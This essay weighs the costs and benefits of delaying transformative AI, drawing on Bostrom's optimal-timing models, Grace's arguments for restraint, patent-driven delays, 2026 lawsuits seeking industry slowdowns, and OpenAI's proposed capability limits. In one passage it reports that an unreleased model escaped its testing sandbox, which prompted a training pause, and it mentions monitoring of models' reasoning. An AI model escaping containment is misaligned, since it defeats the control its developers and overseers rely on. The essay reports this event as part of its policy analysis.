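A delay to transformative AI is worthwhile if the reduction in the probability of catastrophe, multiplied by the value a catastrophe would destroy, is greater than what people lose by getting AI's benefits later. People who argue about slowing AI disagree about all three quantities, including whether a delay would reduce the probability at all.

### 170,000 deaths a day

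The simplest version counts only the lives of people alive now. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) puts the number of deaths worldwide at 170,000 a day. That is 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the population. If AI ended all deaths as soon as it arrived, which is the assumption most favourable to haste, a year's delay would lead to the deaths of about 0.75% of people, while extinction would kill everyone. So the delay saves lives on balance if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points.

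The break-even point is lower if AI is dangerous. If AI had a 20% chance of killing everyone, the people who died during the delay would have had only an 80% chance of being saved, so cutting the risk by 0.6 percentage points would be enough to offset their deaths. If AI would prevent only half of all deaths, that figure halves. A slow rollout of new medicines makes little difference, because a year's delay pushes the whole rollout back by a year.

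Bostrom counts years of life instead of lives. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. He also assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could hold everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice were to launch it immediately or never, launching would raise life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97%, since 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

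An average like this can justify very unattractive gambles. Killing 97% of people at random and giving the rest 1,400 years would pass the same test. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, and some of his later models allow for this caution.

He then asks how long it is worth waiting for AI to become safer. Let *p₀* be the risk of catastrophe if AI launches today, *r* the rate at which safety work reduces that risk, *m₀* the yearly death rate before AI, and *m₁* the rate after it. People now alive can expect the most years of life if the delay is

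*t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]*

or if there is no delay, when the formula gives a negative number.

Suppose the risk starts at 20% and safety work cuts it by a tenth each year. Bostrom sets the annual death rate, *m₀*, at 2.5%, because at that constant rate people live another 40 years on average. The best delay is then about eight months. But the best delay in this model depends on how many people die during the wait, and only 0.75% of people now die each year, because most are fairly young. At that rate, the best delay is about eleven years. This is slightly too long, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, but it is much closer to the truth than eight months. The simplified death rate is therefore a large part of why the model gives such a short delay.

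### When future generations count

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, considered a utilitarian who cares equally about everyone who might ever live. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few years would lose very little compared with extinction. Bostrom calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. At that rate, a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by one in a billion.

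On this view, the main danger of waiting is that something else, such as a war or an engineered disease, might destroy humanity before AI could help prevent it. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs that danger against the danger from AI. Waiting helps as long as each year reduces the risk from AI by more than humanity's yearly risk from everything else. In every row below, the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. In the last row, other dangers carry an illustrative 0.1% risk of extinction each year, and safe AI would remove it.

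| Who counts | Cost of waiting a year | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive, Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% of them die | 8 months | 19% |
| People now alive, today's death rate | 0.75% of them die | 11 years | 6% |
| Everyone who might ever live | 0.1% risk of extinction | 29 years | 1% |

On these assumptions, the last column also shows that someone who cares only about people now alive should want no delay if they think the risk is already below 6%. Grace (2022) reported in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that the median machine-learning researcher in surveys put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5–10%. At that level, waiting and going ahead are nearly equally good for people now alive. Waiting is still clearly better for future generations, provided that it makes AI safer.

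Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. People who care mainly about their own survival should accept a larger risk, as the table also suggests. Binder concludes that spreading safety techniques could sometimes increase the danger, because it might persuade selfish developers that the gamble had become worth taking.

### The case for slowing down

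Katja Grace, an AI researcher, thought people worried about AI had dismissed slowing it too quickly. They were willing to spend years on extremely ambitious technical plans but treated a modest delay as impossible. She argued that even one extra year would give humanity eight billion person-years, of which people would need to use only a tiny share well. Relations between governments can improve in that time. Public opinion can change within weeks, as it did early in the Covid-19 pandemic, so a short delay might lead people to choose a longer one.

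She also argued that restraint is common. Many countries have barely pursued human cloning or the genetic modification of children, although no treaty binds them all and a country that went ahead might gain an advantage. States abandoned most of the thirty-odd nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. In England, builders avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. Historians probably undercount such cases, because a technology nobody built leaves few records.

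The sawmill example suggests that doubt about the law can delay a technology even when no law forbids it. Grace argues that regulators can slow a field without understanding it, because obstructing something takes less knowledge than making it work. Patent owners and novelists could likewise hold up a developer without knowing anything about AI safety.

Medicine could keep improving even if work on the most dangerous AI systems slowed. Grace thought that wider use of existing techniques, and research on AI built for medical problems, could do a lot for health and longevity. If she is right, a delay would sacrifice fewer benefits than the 0.75% calculation assumes. She also questioned whether racing makes sense when winning may mean that everyone dies, and she tentatively thought that some effort to slow AI would be good.

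### The case for pressing on

People will die during a delay, and most of them will have had no say in it. Bostrom argues that those who are old, ill or poor have the least to lose from an early launch and the most to gain. A policy that gives extra weight to the worst off should therefore favour a shorter delay. One of Grace's own examples of restraint shows how harmful caution can be. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against the bacterium strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s. Strep A killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide during that time, though nobody knows how many of them a vaccine would have saved.

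AI also lacks several features that made restraint easier in the past. States dropped some weapons projects because the work would have taken decades, produced nothing useful in the meantime and depended on a single institution. AI companies earn money from each new model, and many organisations can build one.

A badly designed pause could increase the risk. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways this might happen. Research might move to less careful companies or into secret military programmes. If a pause came too early and seemed pointless, people might refuse a later one that mattered more. Enforcing a pause could require a powerful surveillance system, and a temporary ban could become permanent. The world would also spend longer exposed to existing AI and to other dangers that better AI might reduce.

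He thinks the best time for a pause is after somebody has built a system with general human-level abilities but before it is widely released. Researchers could then test the system itself and use its help. From that point, he expects safety to improve very rapidly for weeks or months, quickly for about another year, and slowly after that. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to speed up development until that point and then pause briefly.

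This is the best argument against an early delay, because it accepts that the risk is serious and identifies when extra time would do the most good. But it depends on developers being willing to pause at that stage. Bostrom concedes that the leader's advantage is only a few months and that strong competition leaves less room for such a pause. If no developer will pause then, an early delay may be the only one available.

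*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* has drawn sharp criticism. In a forum discussion, one reader expected people to quote it as a general argument for acceleration, despite its statement that it supports no particular policy. Häggström treated it as such an argument in *Full speed ahead* and called the position abhorrent. Bostrom had warned in the post introducing the paper that he had left out future generations and other important factors. Including them can turn a wait of years into one of decades.

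### A delay that nobody planned

These arguments mostly concern deliberate delay for the sake of safety. A delay caused by a patent or copyright dispute has no connection with how dangerous AI is. Its length depends on the courts, the owner's demands and how soon engineers find a substitute. It is also likely to come early, because developers need methods, data and chips before they have a finished system to test. In Bostrom's model, time is less valuable at that stage.

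A developer that chooses to stop can decide what to do with the time. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped from its *sandbox*, an isolated environment for testing. The company moved resources to safety work, according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes work on securing its research systems, monitoring models' written reasoning, and alignment (getting models to do what their developers intend). A developer in a patent dispute may instead spend the time getting around the patent.

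A delay that nobody planned can still be useful. In the earlier example, where the risk starts at 20%, a year of ordinary safety research cuts it by two percentage points, and people now alive need a cut of only 0.6 points to benefit overall. A year's delay to every developer would therefore save lives on balance even if safety research continued at a third of its normal pace. If the risk started at 5%, the delay would cause more deaths than it prevented even with safety research at full pace, because the risk would fall by 0.5 points, less than the 0.7 needed to break even.

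Blocking rights can also slow safety research. American patent law has almost no exemption for research. In *Madey v. Duke* (2002), the appeals court for patent cases held that a university could infringe a patent through research even if it made no money from it. Owners rarely sue academics, so secrecy is probably the larger obstacle. Outside safety researchers cannot examine a closed model's weights or training data without permission, so they may spend the delay studying older or weaker models.

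Most owners will also end the delay for money. A patent assertion company has no reason to ask whether a developer's safety tests are finished before it accepts a settlement. The richest developers and those in the greatest hurry are the most likely to pay quickly, and neither wealth nor hurry makes a developer careful. Patents could even encourage the shift into military programmes that worries Bostrom, because they can't stop the American government.

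Delay caused by fragmented ownership avoids some of the dangers of a formal pause. It needs no new regulator or international inspections, and it is unlikely to become permanent, because patents expire and most owners want to be paid. It also doesn't use up public support for a later pause. If it held back every developer by a few months, it would probably do a little good, unless the risk was already low or safety research stopped too. But delay of this kind is a poor thing to hope for, because blocking rights rarely affect all developers equally, and delaying only the most careful of the leading developers would probably do harm.

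### An essay, three replies and a lawsuit

Developers could instead agree to slow down. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together and strengthen its safety measures. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said publicly the same day that they agreed with him. Six days later, four of the companies' chatbot subscribers sued them in a federal court in California. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reported that the plaintiffs want to represent subscribers across the country and allege an unlawful deal to slow progress, which they say would make subscriptions less valuable.

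The subscribers complain that the companies agreed on restraint among themselves. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to the companies asking for regulation or for an exemption from competition law. Amodei had anticipated the legal problem and suggested that the government issue a narrow waiver for some conversations about safety. Altman replied that the companies could start without one.

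No ruling in the case is known as of early December 2026. The subscribers will have to show that an essay and three public replies amount to an agreement, but each company could say it merely held the same opinion. They also point to a July statement by senior staff at several developers, but it asked governments to act, and competition law generally permits such requests. A waiver looks unlikely soon. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would support an exemption, and President Trump rejected the calls for regulation.

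Developers that stop together because they fear a catastrophe may therefore have to defend themselves in court, while a single patent owner that stops a developer to collect money usually does not have to.

### Asking a judge to stop development

On 12 November 2026 a group of non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco, asking the court to prohibit further development of the most advanced models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* is based on a California law against unfair business practices, and its evidence is largely the companies' own statements. It cites Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly" and Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe.

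If that 25% referred only to extinction, it would be far above the 6% risk at which, in the earlier example, waiting stopped benefiting people now alive. But Amodei's phrase could cover lesser disasters too. A judge would also have to decide whether a state law on business practices allows a court to halt a whole line of research, and an order against five American companies would not bind their Chinese rivals.

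Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) describes similar cases brought by American states. In September Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the request was still pending in mid-November. OpenAI responded that it had already paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had more safeguards. In October eight other states sued OpenAI, seeking an order against self-improving models unless the company can ensure that the models are aligned with human values.

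The non-profits' case also has no known ruling. OpenAI could end a patent injunction by buying a licence, but to lift the orders that the states want, it would have to accept oversight or show that its models were aligned. That makes OpenAI more likely to spend the delay on safety, though a court would need expert help to judge whether it had met the condition.

### Limits on how capable AI may become

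Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed another approach on 30 November. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how much more capable than people superintelligence can become. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would agree on the limits and put safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

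Such a scheme needs a way to measure capability. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested basing the limits partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better). The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics. Developers would not cross the first limit until their monitoring of AI behaviour had reached a specified milestone.

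Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December that each company measures the loss on its own private code, so the losses cannot be compared. The measure also covers only *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's index of capability and o1 scores 142.5, because o1 gained its advantage in later training. A developer could therefore stay within the limit while making its models more capable through reinforcement learning, which rewards them for outputs that score well. Kaplan warned that this might be more dangerous.

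His objection is serious, but it concerns how a limit would be measured more than whether to have one. Developers could give outside evaluators a common set of tests that covers finished models, and Kaplan himself proposed placing evaluators inside the companies. Neither of OpenAI's essays names anyone outside the industry to check compliance.

As of 7 December, the limits are still a proposal, and developers are not known to have agreed to adopt them. If the companies signed an agreement, the limits would tie any delay to safety, which a royalty dispute cannot do. The subscribers' lawyers could also show the written agreement to the court.
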